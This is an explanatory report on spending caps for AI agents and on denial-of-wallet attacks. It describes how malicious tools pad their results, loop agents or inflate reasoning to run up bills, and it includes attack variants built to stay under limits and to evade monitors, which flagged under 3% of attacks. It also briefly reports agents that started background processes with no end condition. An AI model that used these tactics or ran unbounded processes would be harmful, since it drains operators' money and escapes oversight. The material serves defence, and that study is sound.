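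Mohammadi tested budgets against an attack spread over three time windows. A budget that reset each window let through 72% of the attack. A single budget for all three windows, set at 1.5 times the tolerance, either halted work or had no effect. An operator can instead combine limits over different periods, such as $250 a day and $2,000 a month. This still allows a busy day but caps the month at $2,000, whereas the daily limit alone would allow $7,500 over 30 days.

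Calendar windows also have the boundary problem of fixed-window rate limits, which a total over the last 24 hours avoids.

A window can also end with an event. Under the rule for code edits, the count of unscanned lines falls when the code passes a scan, not as time passes. This suits risks that a check can resolve. A purchase could stop counting toward the limit once someone confirms that the right goods have arrived, but the agent shouldn't be able to give that confirmation.

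### How to add unlike harms

There is no agreed way to convert deleted records, leaked files and hours of downtime into dollars. Mohammadi suggests counting an action against several limits at once, each in its own unit. A company might allow its agents $250,000 in losses, 100 deleted records and 500 emails to strangers a day, and refuse any action that would exceed one of these limits.

Separate limits can miss a combined risk, just as per-action limits can miss a cumulative one. Kurady and colleagues describe a loan application whose income check, amount and debt-to-income ratio each pass, while the combined risk score is too high. Similarly, an agent that has used 90% of every allowance has not exceeded any limit, but its operator would probably want to know. Converting all usage to dollars and capping the total would catch this, but someone would have to decide what a deleted record is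 worth. A workable compromise is to keep the separate limits and send an alert when several are nearly used up.

Adding up risks can mislead even when every loss is in dollars. Suppose an action has a 4% chance of losing $100,000 and otherwise loses nothing. Its 95th-percentile loss is zero, so Mohammadi's budget would charge nothing for it. The budget would also charge nothing for ten independent actions of this kind, yet the chance that at least one loses $100,000 is about one in three. The paper acknowledges that percentile losses don't add up reliably and mentions an alternative, expected shortfall, which is the average loss in the worst 5% of cases. Each of these actions has an expected shortfall of $80,000, so a $250,000 budget would allow three.

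## Denial of wallet

Stealing a key, as the thief in the Gemini case did, is one form of denial of wallet, though that thief probably wanted the output and ran up the bill as a side effect. An attacker can also run up a victim's bill on purpose without a key.

Denial of wallet comes from the idea of denial of service, in which an attacker floods a website with requests until real visitors can't use it. A site with a fixed number of servers slows down or fails. A site that rents more servers automatically may stay up, but its owner pays for the extra servers.

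### From cloud servers to language models

The security blogger Hoff called this problem "economic denial of sustainability" in the title of a 2008 post, which *A Comprehensive Review of Denial of Wallet Attacks in Serverless Architectures* (2025) cites. *Denial of Wallet* (Kelly, Glavin and Barrett, 2021) applied the idea to serverless computing, in which a cloud provider runs a customer's function whenever a request arrives and charges for the time it takes. The paper defines the attack as intentionally triggering such functions, continually and in large numbers, until the bills exhaust the victim's money.

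Kelly and colleagues knew of no recorded attack, so they calculated what one might cost. If 1,000 hijacked computers each sent 2,000 requests an hour to a function that shrinks photos, the bill would be about $40,000 a month. They consider this rate, roughly one request every two seconds from each computer, slow enough to pass for a real user. An attacker who wants to run up a large bill can keep this up for months. Kelly and colleagues describe a start-up that mistakes the fake traffic for growth and borrows money as a result.

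The Open Web Application Security Project (OWASP), a community that publishes lists of security risks, was already using the term. Its 2025 list for applications built on language models widened an older entry on denial of service into "unbounded consumption", according to Tenable's *What You Must Know About the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*. SC Media's *OWASP warns of ‘unbounded consumption’ risks in AI models* reports that the new entry covered denial of wallet, outages and the theft of intellectual property.

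OWASP (2026) published the next edition in August 2026. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives its ten entries in this order:

1. Prompt injection, in which text tricks a model into following an attacker's instructions
2. Sensitive information disclosure
3. Excessive agency
4. Supply chain risks
5. Data and model poisoning
6. Unbounded consumption
7. Misinformation
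8. Hidden context exposure
9. Vector and embedding weaknesses
10. Improper output handling

Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* reports that unbounded consumption rose from tenth place to sixth and that the entry now centres on cost asymmetry and reasoning models. Cost asymmetry means that a request costs the attacker almost nothing to send but the victim much more to answer. Invicti refers to both a vote and incident data, which didn't always agree, so the rise doesn't measure how often these attacks happen.

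Reasoning models make the asymmetry worse because a short question can lead to a very long answer. *ThinkTrap* (Li, 2026) reports that a single crafted prompt can trigger such an answer, so the attack works even under a strict rate limit. *OTora* describes a version for agents that increases the amount of reasoning or the number of tool calls but leaves the final answer correct, so an operator who checks only the answers would miss it.

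### Paying again for the same tool result

Zhang and colleagues studied an attacker who controls one remote tool that the victim's agent already uses, such as a document search. The attacker doesn't need the victim's password or access to their computers or model. When the agent calls the tool during an ordinary task, the tool returns a result in the expected format, but with padding and a reason to call the tool again. The harness keeps the result in the conversation, so the provider charges for it on every later model call.

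Suppose the tool adds 10,000 tokens of padding to its first result in a 40-call run. The model reads the padding 39 times, which costs $1.56 at the uncached Opus 5.5 price, or about $0.12 if every later call hits the cache. If the tool pads every result, the total cost grows roughly with the square of the number of calls.

The researchers tested six classes of attack on six families of older models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. They did 243 runs, including ordinary runs for comparison. Counting 13 additional runs, they could calculate the cost at list prices for 78 of 256.

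| Class of attack | Average cost | Highest cost | Sessions above $0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct: pads every result | $1.43 | $3.40 | 14 of 16 |
| Changing: varies the format and length of the padding | $1.18 | $2.99 | 12 of 14 |
| Chained: spreads the loop over several tools | $0.48 | $1.07 | 2 of 3 |
| Delayed: starts small and grows later | $0.53 | $0.72 | 17 of 19 |
| Output: leads the model to write long replies | $0.29 | $0.81 | 1 of 3 |
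| Adaptive: tries to stay just below the victim's limit | $0.34 | $1.37 | 5 of 14 |
| No attack | $0.014 | $0.025 | 0 of 9 |

Of the 69 priced attack sessions, 51 cost more than $0.10. A loss of $3.40 would hardly matter to a company, so an attacker needs many sessions to do serious harm. At the average attack cost of $0.82, an operator whose agents ran 1,000 such sessions a day would pay $820 instead of $14.

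The cost depends mostly on how long the attacker can keep the agent working. When the researchers compared sessions with four turns and four tool calls, the attacked ones cost only 0.88 to 1.31 times as much as the ordinary ones. All nine direct attacks on Llama 3.3 ended within two turns. The delayed attack did far more damage to that model because the agent ran longer.

Zhang and colleagues also found that keeping old results in full cost 21% to 36% more than deleting or compressing them, in tests where the results piled up but the agent didn't need them all. Compressing them is safer than deleting them, given how often their agents failed after deletion.

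### Four defences

The researchers propose four checks, which the harness makes before each model call. They tested a strict, a moderate and a relaxed version.

| Check | Moderate setting |
|---|---|
| Prompt size | 20,000 tokens in one call, 50,000 in a session |
| Growth | see the rule below |
| Recursion | 5 tool-using turns in a row, 3 tool calls in a turn, 15 in a session |
| Spend | $0.10 in a session |

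The growth check compares each prompt with the one before it. If p₁ is the size of the first prompt and Δ is the increase since the last call, the moderate version stops the session when

Δ > 10,000, or Δ > 3 × p₁ and Δ > 2,000

The second condition catches smaller jumps in sessions that began with a short prompt, and the 2,000-token minimum keeps it from triggering on trivial ones.

The researchers replayed 41 recorded attacks against all three versions, and the checks stopped every one. The growth check stopped most of them, usually on the second turn. Without it, the other checks stopped most classes of attack only on turns 4 to 6, after 4 to 15 times as much spending. Recorded attacks can't adapt to a defence, so the researchers also built six that stayed below the growth threshold. The other checks stopped all six, and the most expensive reached $0.105.

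In live tests, the checks stopped 23 of 25 attack sessions, and a provider's limit on request size stopped the other two.

The moderate growth check raised 2 false alarms in 1,050 ordinary runs (0.19%), but those runs averaged only about three turns. The moderate recursion check interrupted all 60 longer workflows, which had 8 to 12 steps, at the sixth turn. The researchers then changed it to limit depth only when the history was also growing quickly. The new version interrupted none of the 60, and the full set of checks still stopped all 41 recorded attacks. The $0.10 spending limit stopped 7 of the long workflows before they finished, which led to the cap that rises with verified progress.

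Operators of coding agents couldn't use these settings unchanged, because the median Claude Code call in the *TokTier* traces contained 123,000 tokens, more than even the relaxed limit of 100,000 per call. Zhang and colleagues say that operators should choose their own thresholds.

In one comparison, a much simpler defence, a flat ceiling of 20,000 tokens per prompt, did nearly as well as the growth check. It stopped an example of each class of attack, with no false alarms in the 1,050 runs. It acted later, after an attack had run up 26% of its full cost on average, compared with 5% for the growth check. For an attack that would have cost $3.40, the difference is about $0.70.

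The researchers also searched the code of 3,830 public repositories of tool servers and related software that use the Model Context Protocol. They found signs of at least one of the four safeguards in 71 repositories (1.9%), and none had all four. The search matched code patterns, so it could have missed unusual implementations.

The low figure is also weak evidence that agents are unprotected. A malicious tool server wouldn't limit itself, and Zhang and colleagues argue that the harness should enforce these checks. A scan of harnesses would be better evidence. Khan's catalogue has 12 entries with no working budget feature, which suggests that some harnesses would fail such a scan, but it doesn't show what share.

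### Why the multiples can't be compared

Researchers often report these attacks as a multiple, such as 658 times the normal number of tokens. Studies measure different quantities against different baselines, so a larger multiple doesn't necessarily mean a larger bill.

Zhang and colleagues divide all the input tokens in a session by the input tokens in its first call, and the largest multiple they report is 14,293. Each attack session began with a trigger of 2 to 10 tokens. If the first call held 100 tokens in total, that multiple would mean 1.4 million tokens. For an agent that starts with 20,000 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions, the same 1.4 million would be a multiple of 71. Ordinary sessions also have high multiples. With GPT-4o and no attack, the median was 36 and one session reached 209.

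*Beyond Max Tokens* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tests a malicious tool server that makes an agent go through a series of calls with very long requests before the server returns the real result. On one set of tasks, Mistral Large's average output rose from 87 tokens with an honest tool to 57,255 with the malicious one, or 658 times as many. At the Opus 5.5 output price, that would raise the cost of a task from $0.002 to $1.15.

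The smallest multiple in the same study was 66, for Seed-32B. That model wrote more tokens under attack (85,037), and its multiple was lower only because it already wrote 1,298 without an attack.

The limits in the test also affected the result. Earlier attacks inflated a single reply, so the limit on reply length capped the tokens they could use. An attack over n turns can use up to n times as many. Zhou and colleagues allowed 16,384 tokens per reply and matched their attack to a budget of six tool calls, for a total of 98,304 tokens. The highest average they recorded was 90,298, so a looser limit might well have produced a larger multiple.

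The researchers tested the attack in a simulator, on tasks that needed only one tool. The agents still gave the right answer in 76% to 96% of attacked tasks, depending on the model. Monitors that looked for unsafe or suspicious behaviour flagged fewer than 3% of the attacks, since each step seemed to be part of the job. The attack also roughly halved the speed of other work on the same machines, so a company that runs its own models would notice slower service before a higher bill.

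Zhang and colleagues cite two other papers that measured increases in token use. In *Overthinking Loops in Agents* (Lee, Jang and colleagues, 2026), tools that led an agent round in a cycle raised token use by up to 142 times. In *Clawdrain* (Dong, Feng and Wang, 2026), a malicious add-on raised it 6 to 7 times in a setup close to real use, with a real provider. The smaller figure may be more realistic, because an agent in daily use already reads a lot of text, so the same number of extra tokens is a smaller multiple of its normal use.

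### Filling the memory and the disk

Luo, Dai and colleagues, in *Autonomy Comes with Costs*, looked for attacks that exhaust a machine's resources rather than a budget. Their attacker is an ordinary user who sends requests to an agent through its public web page. Their testing tool, AgentDoS, finds the places in an agent's code that store data, uses a language model to write requests that reach those places, and refines the requests until the agent stops responding.

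AgentDoS found 36 flaws in 16 of 20 popular open-source agents, and 15 of the flaws have numbers in the public catalogue of security flaws. A manual check of 103 places the tool had marked safe found two more. The researchers gave each agent the minimum hardware it needed, so a larger server would take longer to exhaust.

Some of the agents had limits that didn't work together. One allowed about ten turns per session and 30 seconds per download, which limited a file to roughly 300 MB, but nothing capped the total across sessions. The agent never deleted the files, so an attacker could keep opening new sessions until the disk was full. A 10 GB disk would fill after 34 downloads.

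The study measured memory and disk use, so it has no dollar figures to compare with the token studies. But if an operator's storage expanded automatically, the same flaw would increase the operator's bill instead of causing a crash.

Agents can also use up resources this way without an attacker. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), agents with access to email, a chat service and files responded to harmless requests by starting background processes with no end condition.

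### Money or service

A cap limits the operator's loss from a denial-of-wallet attack, which would otherwise keep growing until someone noticed. But an attacker can still use up the cap, which stops everyone's legitimate work. Kelly and colleagues wrote in 2021 that timeouts and request limits shift the attack from exhausting finances to exhausting resources.

Zhou and colleagues found the same thing with agents. Limits on tokens and tool calls held down the worst-case cost, but the attack still worked on most models and used as much of the allowance as possible.

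Suppose a company limits its customer-service agent to $500 a day. Ordinary sessions cost $0.014 each, so the budget would cover about 35,700 of them. An attacker whose sessions cost the company $0.82 each can use it up with 610. The company then loses the $500 and the agent's service until the next day. The attacker can time this for the morning of a sale, for example, or repeat it every day, which would cost the company about $15,000 a month. A monthly cap of $15,000 wouldn't help, because an attacker who used it up on the 2nd could stop the service for four weeks.

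Adding a limit of $0.10 per session raises the number of attack sessions needed from 610 to 5,000. That makes the attack easier to notice and gives the company more time to respond. The limit helps less if the attacker controls a tool, because the company's own customers then start the sessions.

The cap is still usually the better choice unless an interruption would cost more than the bill, as it could for the online shop.

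A shared limit can also hide the attacker. Luo and colleagues describe an attacker who uses up almost all of a resource and then stops. The next honest user goes over the limit with a normal request, and the logs make that user look responsible for the failure.

### Separate budgets for users and tools

An operator can reduce the damage by giving each user a separate budget within the overall cap. If the company in the example allows each customer $2 a day, one account can take at most $2 of the $500, and the attacker needs 250 accounts to use it all. In general, the number of accounts needed is

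overall cap ÷ budget per user

A user budget is only a small obstacle to attackers unless accounts are hard to get. Kelly and colleagues warn that attackers can create fake users in bulk, and cite an estimate that 9% to 15% of Twitter accounts were bots. If each new account requires a $5 deposit, 250 accounts cost the attacker $1,250, more than the attack costs the company on the first day.

The company could also reserve part of the budget for established customers. If it reserves $300 of the $500 for accounts more than a month old, an attacker with new accounts can use up only the remaining $200. New customers would lose service during an attack, but established ones wouldn't.

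Per-user budgets don't work well against a malicious tool, because it inflates the cost of every session that uses it. Hundreds of honest customers would reach their $2 limits even though the attacker had no account. The operator also needs a budget for each tool, which should include the cost of rereading the tool's results. In the earlier example, the tool returned 10,000 tokens of padding, but the harness should count 390,000 against the tool's budget. Once that budget is used up, the harness can compress the tool's old results and refuse further calls to it, so the agent can continue with its other tools.

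The chained attack spreads its calls over several tools to avoid this kind of check. A shared budget for each server's tools would catch the attack if it used only one server, but an attacker with several servers could divide the cost among them. The overall cap and the session cap are therefore still needed.

Separate budgets also stop some legitimate work. A customer with an unusually long question may use up their budget while most of the $500 is unspent. A tool that returns long legal documents can have much the same token count as one that pads its results. The operator can give a trusted tool a larger allowance, but an attacker who takes over that tool gets it too.

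## Choosing the level of a cap

The caps in the earlier examples, such as $8 for a research task and $500 a day for a customer-service agent, were only illustrative. An operator can choose a real cap by starting from the costs of past runs, which show how much an ordinary job needs.

### What runs cost

*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) has the best public data on the cost of everyday agent work. It covers logs of 4,265 sessions in which 43 developers used Claude Code or Codex, and prices the tokens at list rates. A session can contain many user requests.

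| Unit | Median | Mean | 90th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model call | $0.07 | $0.11 | $0.20 | $0.72 |
| One user request | $0.33 | $1.01 | $2.44 | $9.33 |
| One session | $0.61 | $9.70 | $13.40 | $178 |

The average session cost 16 times as much as the median one, because a few very long sessions pulled the average up. The most expensive 1% cost at least $178 each, so they made up at least 18% of all spending. A cap of ten times the median, or $6.10, would stop more than one session in ten.

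Costs like these roughly follow a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the cost follows a bell curve. Two numbers describe it, the median m and the spread σ (sigma):

mean = m × e^(σ²/2)

99th percentile = m × e^(2.33 × σ)

The request costs fit a σ of about 1.5 and the session costs a σ of about 2.4.

Repeated runs of a single task vary much less. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, Smékal (2026) had the Kimi K3 model fix five software bugs, with many versions of each prompt and 15 runs per version. Costs for the same prompt typically spread by a factor of 1.34, or a σ of about 0.3, which puts the 99th percentile at only twice the median. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* found some runs of the same task that differed 30-fold in tokens, although on average the most expensive of four runs cost about twice as much as the cheapest.

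So most of the spread in a company's logs probably comes from differences between jobs. An operator who separates jobs by type can set a tighter cap for each type. The sorting should rely on recorded usage, because people are bad at predicting how much a job will use. In the same study, 6.7% of the tasks that experts expected to take under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average task rated at over an hour.

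### A cap on each run and a cap on the day

Suppose an agent does 1,000 runs a day, and the cost of a run is lognormally distributed with a median of $1 and a σ of 1, a smaller spread than that of the requests in *TraceLab*. The mean cost is then $1.65, the 95th percentile is $5.18 and the 99th percentile is $10.24.

A cap of $10.24 on each run stops about 10 of the 1,000 runs in a day. It also allows total spending of $10,240 a day, over six times the expected $1,650. If a software update doubled the cost of every run, the cap would stop about 51 runs a day, but the other 949 would finish and the day would cost about $2,950.

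A cap on the day's total can stop that much sooner. If the runs are independent, cheap and expensive ones largely cancel out, so the total is easy to predict. The standard deviation of one run's cost is $2.16, and for the sum of n independent runs it grows only with the square root of n:

$2.16 × √1,000 ≈ $68

A daily cap of $1,920 is four of these standard deviations above the expected $1,650, so ordinary daily spending would almost never reach it. With the faulty update, the agent would reach it after about 650 runs.

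The daily cap can't replace the cap on each run. With only a daily cap, the first run of the morning could get stuck in a loop, spend the whole $1,920 and leave nothing for the other 999. A per-run cap stops that run at $10.24, and the rest go ahead. The operator still needs the daily cap for faults that many runs share.

Real runs are rarely independent. For example, customers may all send longer documents at the end of the month. If such shared causes move the day's average cost up or down by about 10%, the standard deviation of the total rises from $68 to about $180, and about one ordinary day in fifteen would exceed $1,920. Recorded daily totals are therefore a better guide than the formula. The number of runs matters too, because 1,200 normal runs would cost about $1,980. The operator could raise the daily cap as more runs start, but then a fault that starts too many runs would also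 raise the cap, so the number of runs would need its own limit.

### Tasks with little or no history

Estimating a high percentile takes a lot of data. With 100 recorded runs, there is a 37% chance (0.99^100) that none is above the true 99th percentile, in which case even the largest recorded cost is too low a cap. With 300 runs, the chance falls to 5%. An operator with only 50 runs might do better to set the cap at twice the largest recorded cost.

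An operator can estimate the cost of a new task with a cheap trial run. Smékal measured how cost varied with the wording of the prompt and the model's reasoning effort on four tasks, then predicted costs on a fifth. Without a trial run, the predictions were typically off by 161%. One trial run costing $0.11 cut the error to 36%, and ten runs costing $1.13 cut it to 25%. A prediction from one trial run had to be multiplied by 1.9 to cover the true cost in 90% of the settings.

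That factor covers the average cost of a setting, but single runs vary around the average. At a spread of 1.34, covering 95% of runs takes another factor of about 1.6. With both factors, a task predicted to cost $0.50 would need a cap of about $1.50. The method has only been tried on five tasks and one model, which solved four of the tasks at least 98% of the time, so there is little evidence about how it works on tasks the agent often fails, where a cap matters most.

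### When raising a cap is worth it

An operator who sets a cap at a percentile of usage knows what share of runs it will stop, but not whether those runs are worth continuing. The operator should raise the cap as long as the expected value of the runs that would then succeed exceeds the expected waste on runs that would fail anyway.

Let Δ be the proposed increase, s the share of stopped runs that would succeed within it, a the average extra amount those runs would spend, and V the value of a finished job. Raising the cap pays when

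s × (V − a) > (1 − s) × Δ

The money a run has already spent doesn't appear, because it is gone either way.

Suppose ten runs a day reach a $10 cap and the operator considers raising it to $15. Two of them would succeed after spending another $3 each, and the other eight would spend the extra $5 and fail, wasting $40. If a finished job is worth $25, the two successful runs bring in 2 × ($25 − $3) = $44, and the operator should raise the cap. If it is worth $20, they bring in $34, and the cap should stay at $10. The operator should test large increases as well as small ones, because if no run succeeds between $10 and $12 but several do at $14, testing only a $2 increase would miss those successes.

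The value V is what the operator would otherwise pay to get the job done. If a fresh attempt usually succeeds for $1.65, finishing a run that has already used $10 is worth very little.

The share s probably falls as runs get more expensive. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* compared four runs of each task and found that accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest run to the second cheapest, then levelled off. The expensive runs repeatedly viewed and edited the same files. The models also generally used more tokens on the 100 tasks that all eight failed than on the 230 that all eight solved. The difference was under 0.5 million tokens for GPT-5 but about 2 million for Kimi-K2.

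In *Self-Programmed Execution for Language Model Agents*, O'Connor (2026) found a similar contrast in tests of a new kind of harness. On one set of programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 26.9 turns when it failed and 10.1 when it succeeded, while GPT-5.4 averaged 10.4 turns when it failed and 7.1 when it succeeded. A tight cap would probably save more with Claude Opus 4.6, because the length of a run better distinguishes its failures from its successes.

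Records of capped runs are misleading evidence on these questions. A run that the harness stopped at $10 is recorded as a $10 failure, although it might have succeeded at $11, so the records contain no information about s above the cap. Setting the cap from these records can also push it down. Suppose the operator in the worked example resets the cap every month to the 99th percentile of cost among runs that finished without being stopped. The cap falls from $10.24 to $7.81, then to $6.59, even though the work hasn't changed.

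To learn what stopped runs would do with a higher cap, the operator could resume two of the ten stopped runs each day, chosen at random, with a ceiling of $50 each. This would cost at most about $80 a day and cover about 60 stopped runs in a month. Raising the cap only for runs with verified progress is cheaper, but the operator would learn nothing about the others.

The rule also doesn't account for damage a run might do, and past costs don't show how much damage is acceptable. If an agent has never paid anyone more than $400, its records don't show whether the people affected could afford a mistaken $400 payment. Limits on payments, messages and deletions have to be based on the loss those people could bear.

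### What caps cost in results

For routine coding work, a cap well above the usual cost seems to lose few results. O'Connor ran Codex with GPT-5.4 on 80 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench at three levels of reasoning effort. A competing harness had a $5 cap per task and never reached it. Codex had no cap, so O'Connor recalculated its bill as if every run above $5 had cost exactly $5.

| Reasoning effort | Tasks solved | Runs above $5 | Actual cost | Cost with a $5 cap |
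|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 38 of 80 | 1 | $39.43 | $37.83 |
| Medium | 39 of 80 | 1 | $46.96 | $40.67 |
| High | 43 of 80 | 2 | $83.86 | $69.22 |

The most expensive run in O'Connor's cost analysis cost $12.66. At high effort, a $5 cap would have affected two runs and cut the bill by 17.5%. The analysis doesn't give the outcomes of the runs above $5, so the cap might have lost up to two solved tasks. Even if it had lost both, the average cost per solved task would have fallen from $1.95 to $1.69. On 300 bug-fixing tasks from SWE-bench Lite, no Codex run cost more than $4.16, so the same cap would have made no difference.

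Caps are more likely to prevent success on problems at the edge of what a model can do. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), from the research organisation Epoch AI, describes a test of 68 unsolved problems posed or popularised by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Models must write their proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets software check every step. Five models each got one attempt per problem, limited to $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, for $218 and $247, and the other four models solved none. All the other attempts ran out of budget.

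Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts, with larger budgets and varying setups, and it solved five problems in all.

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |

The $300 cap therefore excluded every recorded solution to the last three problems. Finding those solutions was expensive because Epoch AI also made 172 attempts on most of the other problems and solved none of them. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the original test, so the three extra solutions cost roughly $70,000 each.

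A smaller increase might have been better value. Based on the success rates in the table, one attempt at each problem with a $700 cap would solve about one more problem than the $300 cap did, and the failed attempts would cost about $26,000 more. The estimate is rough because it rests on ten attempts with varying setups. It is also hard to say whether the extra solution is worth $26,000, because solutions to open problems have no market price.

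Some problems could be solved even though Astra reached the cap on them. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 by 29 October, and many of the solutions were in a batch of more than 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month. Some of Astra's failed attempts may have found the right argument. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, warn that writing a proof in Lean can cost more than finding it, since the model may first have to prove standard results that the Lean library lacks. They still prefer a fixed, published budget, because companies that announce AI proofs often don't disclose how many attempts they made or what they spent. Astra's score of 3% is hard to interpret without knowing that the cap was $300.

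### Caps on people

Companies also cap what each employee's agents may spend. Uber used up its 2026 budget for AI coding tools by April, according to *Uber's AI Budget Depletion Sparks Industry-Wide Spending Caps* (Miller, 2026), a short article on an investment news site. Uber was therefore spending at about three times the planned rate, and it then limited each employee to $1,500 a month on agentic coding tools. Lichtenberg also reports that the budget lasted four months, and that Amazon spent $500 million on AI in a single month after giving staff access without usage caps. Neither article gives a source for these figures, so they are weaker evidence than an audited account or a company statement.

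At the average session cost in *TraceLab*, $1,500 would pay for about 155 sessions a month, which is plenty for most developers. At the 99th-percentile cost, it would pay for only eight. Like a cap per run, a cap per person doesn't limit total spending, so the company would need a cap on that too.

Past usage is a poor guide to what people need if the company has rewarded them for using more. Miller reports that Meta employees deliberately overused AI tools, a practice known as "tokenmaxxing", and that Meta and Amazon have since removed internal leaderboards. A cap set at the 99th percentile of usage from that period would be far too high.

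A flat amount also ignores how much more some people's agents can usefully do. Chris Talevi, security chief at the software company Domino Data Lab, agreed an annual budget with the finance chief and divided it into monthly token allowances based on the value each employee was expected to add, according to IT Brew's *A survival guide for your AI bills*. Employees can approve their own increases, but the allowance would still stop an agent that loops overnight if the tool pauses until the employee approves. It wouldn't stop an employee who approves every request without looking.

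Most companies seem to set their overall agent budgets too low. In a July 2026 survey described in IDC's *The Agent Economy Is Scaling Faster Than It Can Be Metered* (2026), 67% of enterprises had exceeded their agent budget by more than 10% in the past year.

| Overrun | Share of enterprises |
|---|---|
| 10% to 25% | 43.1% |
| 26% to 50% | 18.5% |
| More than 50% | 5.4% |

A margin of 50% above the forecast would have covered about 95% of them. Roughly half of the companies that overspent postponed other IT projects to make up for it, so a budget that is too low can delay other work. But IDC, a market-research firm that sells advice on this subject, doesn't separate companies whose runs cost more than expected from those that simply ran more agents. The first group may need better caps, while the second may only need a larger budget.

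### When to reset a cap

A change in price makes a dollar cap too tight or too loose. If prices rise by half in the worked example, the $10.24 per-run cap stops 27 runs a day instead of 10, and the agent reaches the daily cap after about 830 runs, which someone will notice on the first day. If prices halve, nobody complains, but the per-run cap stops only about one run in 800, and a fault could more than double the new normal cost of $825 a day without reaching the $1,920 daily cap.

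Token prices have fallen substantially within a year. Zhu and colleagues priced recent Opus models at $5 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million cached ones, but Opus 5.5 costs $4 and $0.20. With the mix of tokens in their data, the same work would cost about 56% as much on Opus 5.5, assuming the charge for writing to the cache fell in proportion to the input price. A cap based on the old costs would therefore allow nearly twice as much work as intended.

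An operator can correct for a price change without new runs if the logs list each type of token separately. The size of the correction depends on the mix of tokens. Output made up 11% of the cost in *TraceLab* but 51% in Smékal's runs, so doubling the output price would raise the first bill by about a tenth and the second by about half.

A new model requires new runs to set the cap, because it may use a different number of tokens for the same job. Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used on average over 1.5 million more tokens than GPT-5 on the same tasks. The problem applies to token caps as well as dollar caps. Eric Syphard of the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton told IT Brew that a cheaper model may use many more tokens if it has to repeat a task to get it right.

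The cost of running the same model also depends on how people use it. In Smékal's tests, the average run cost $0.12 at low reasoning effort and $0.56 at the maximum. Replacing a full specification with a short description of the problem raised costs by 30% on average, and by 115% on one task. A cap based on carefully written requests may therefore be too low once the rest of the company starts using the agent.

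A change in the number of stopped runs is an early sign that a cap is out of date. At 1,000 runs a day, a cap at the 99th percentile should stop about 10 a day, and chance alone would rarely make it stop none or more than 20. If it stops 40 a day for a week, either the work has changed or something is broken, and the operator should find out which before raising the cap. If it stops none for a week, costs have probably fallen and the operator should lower the cap.
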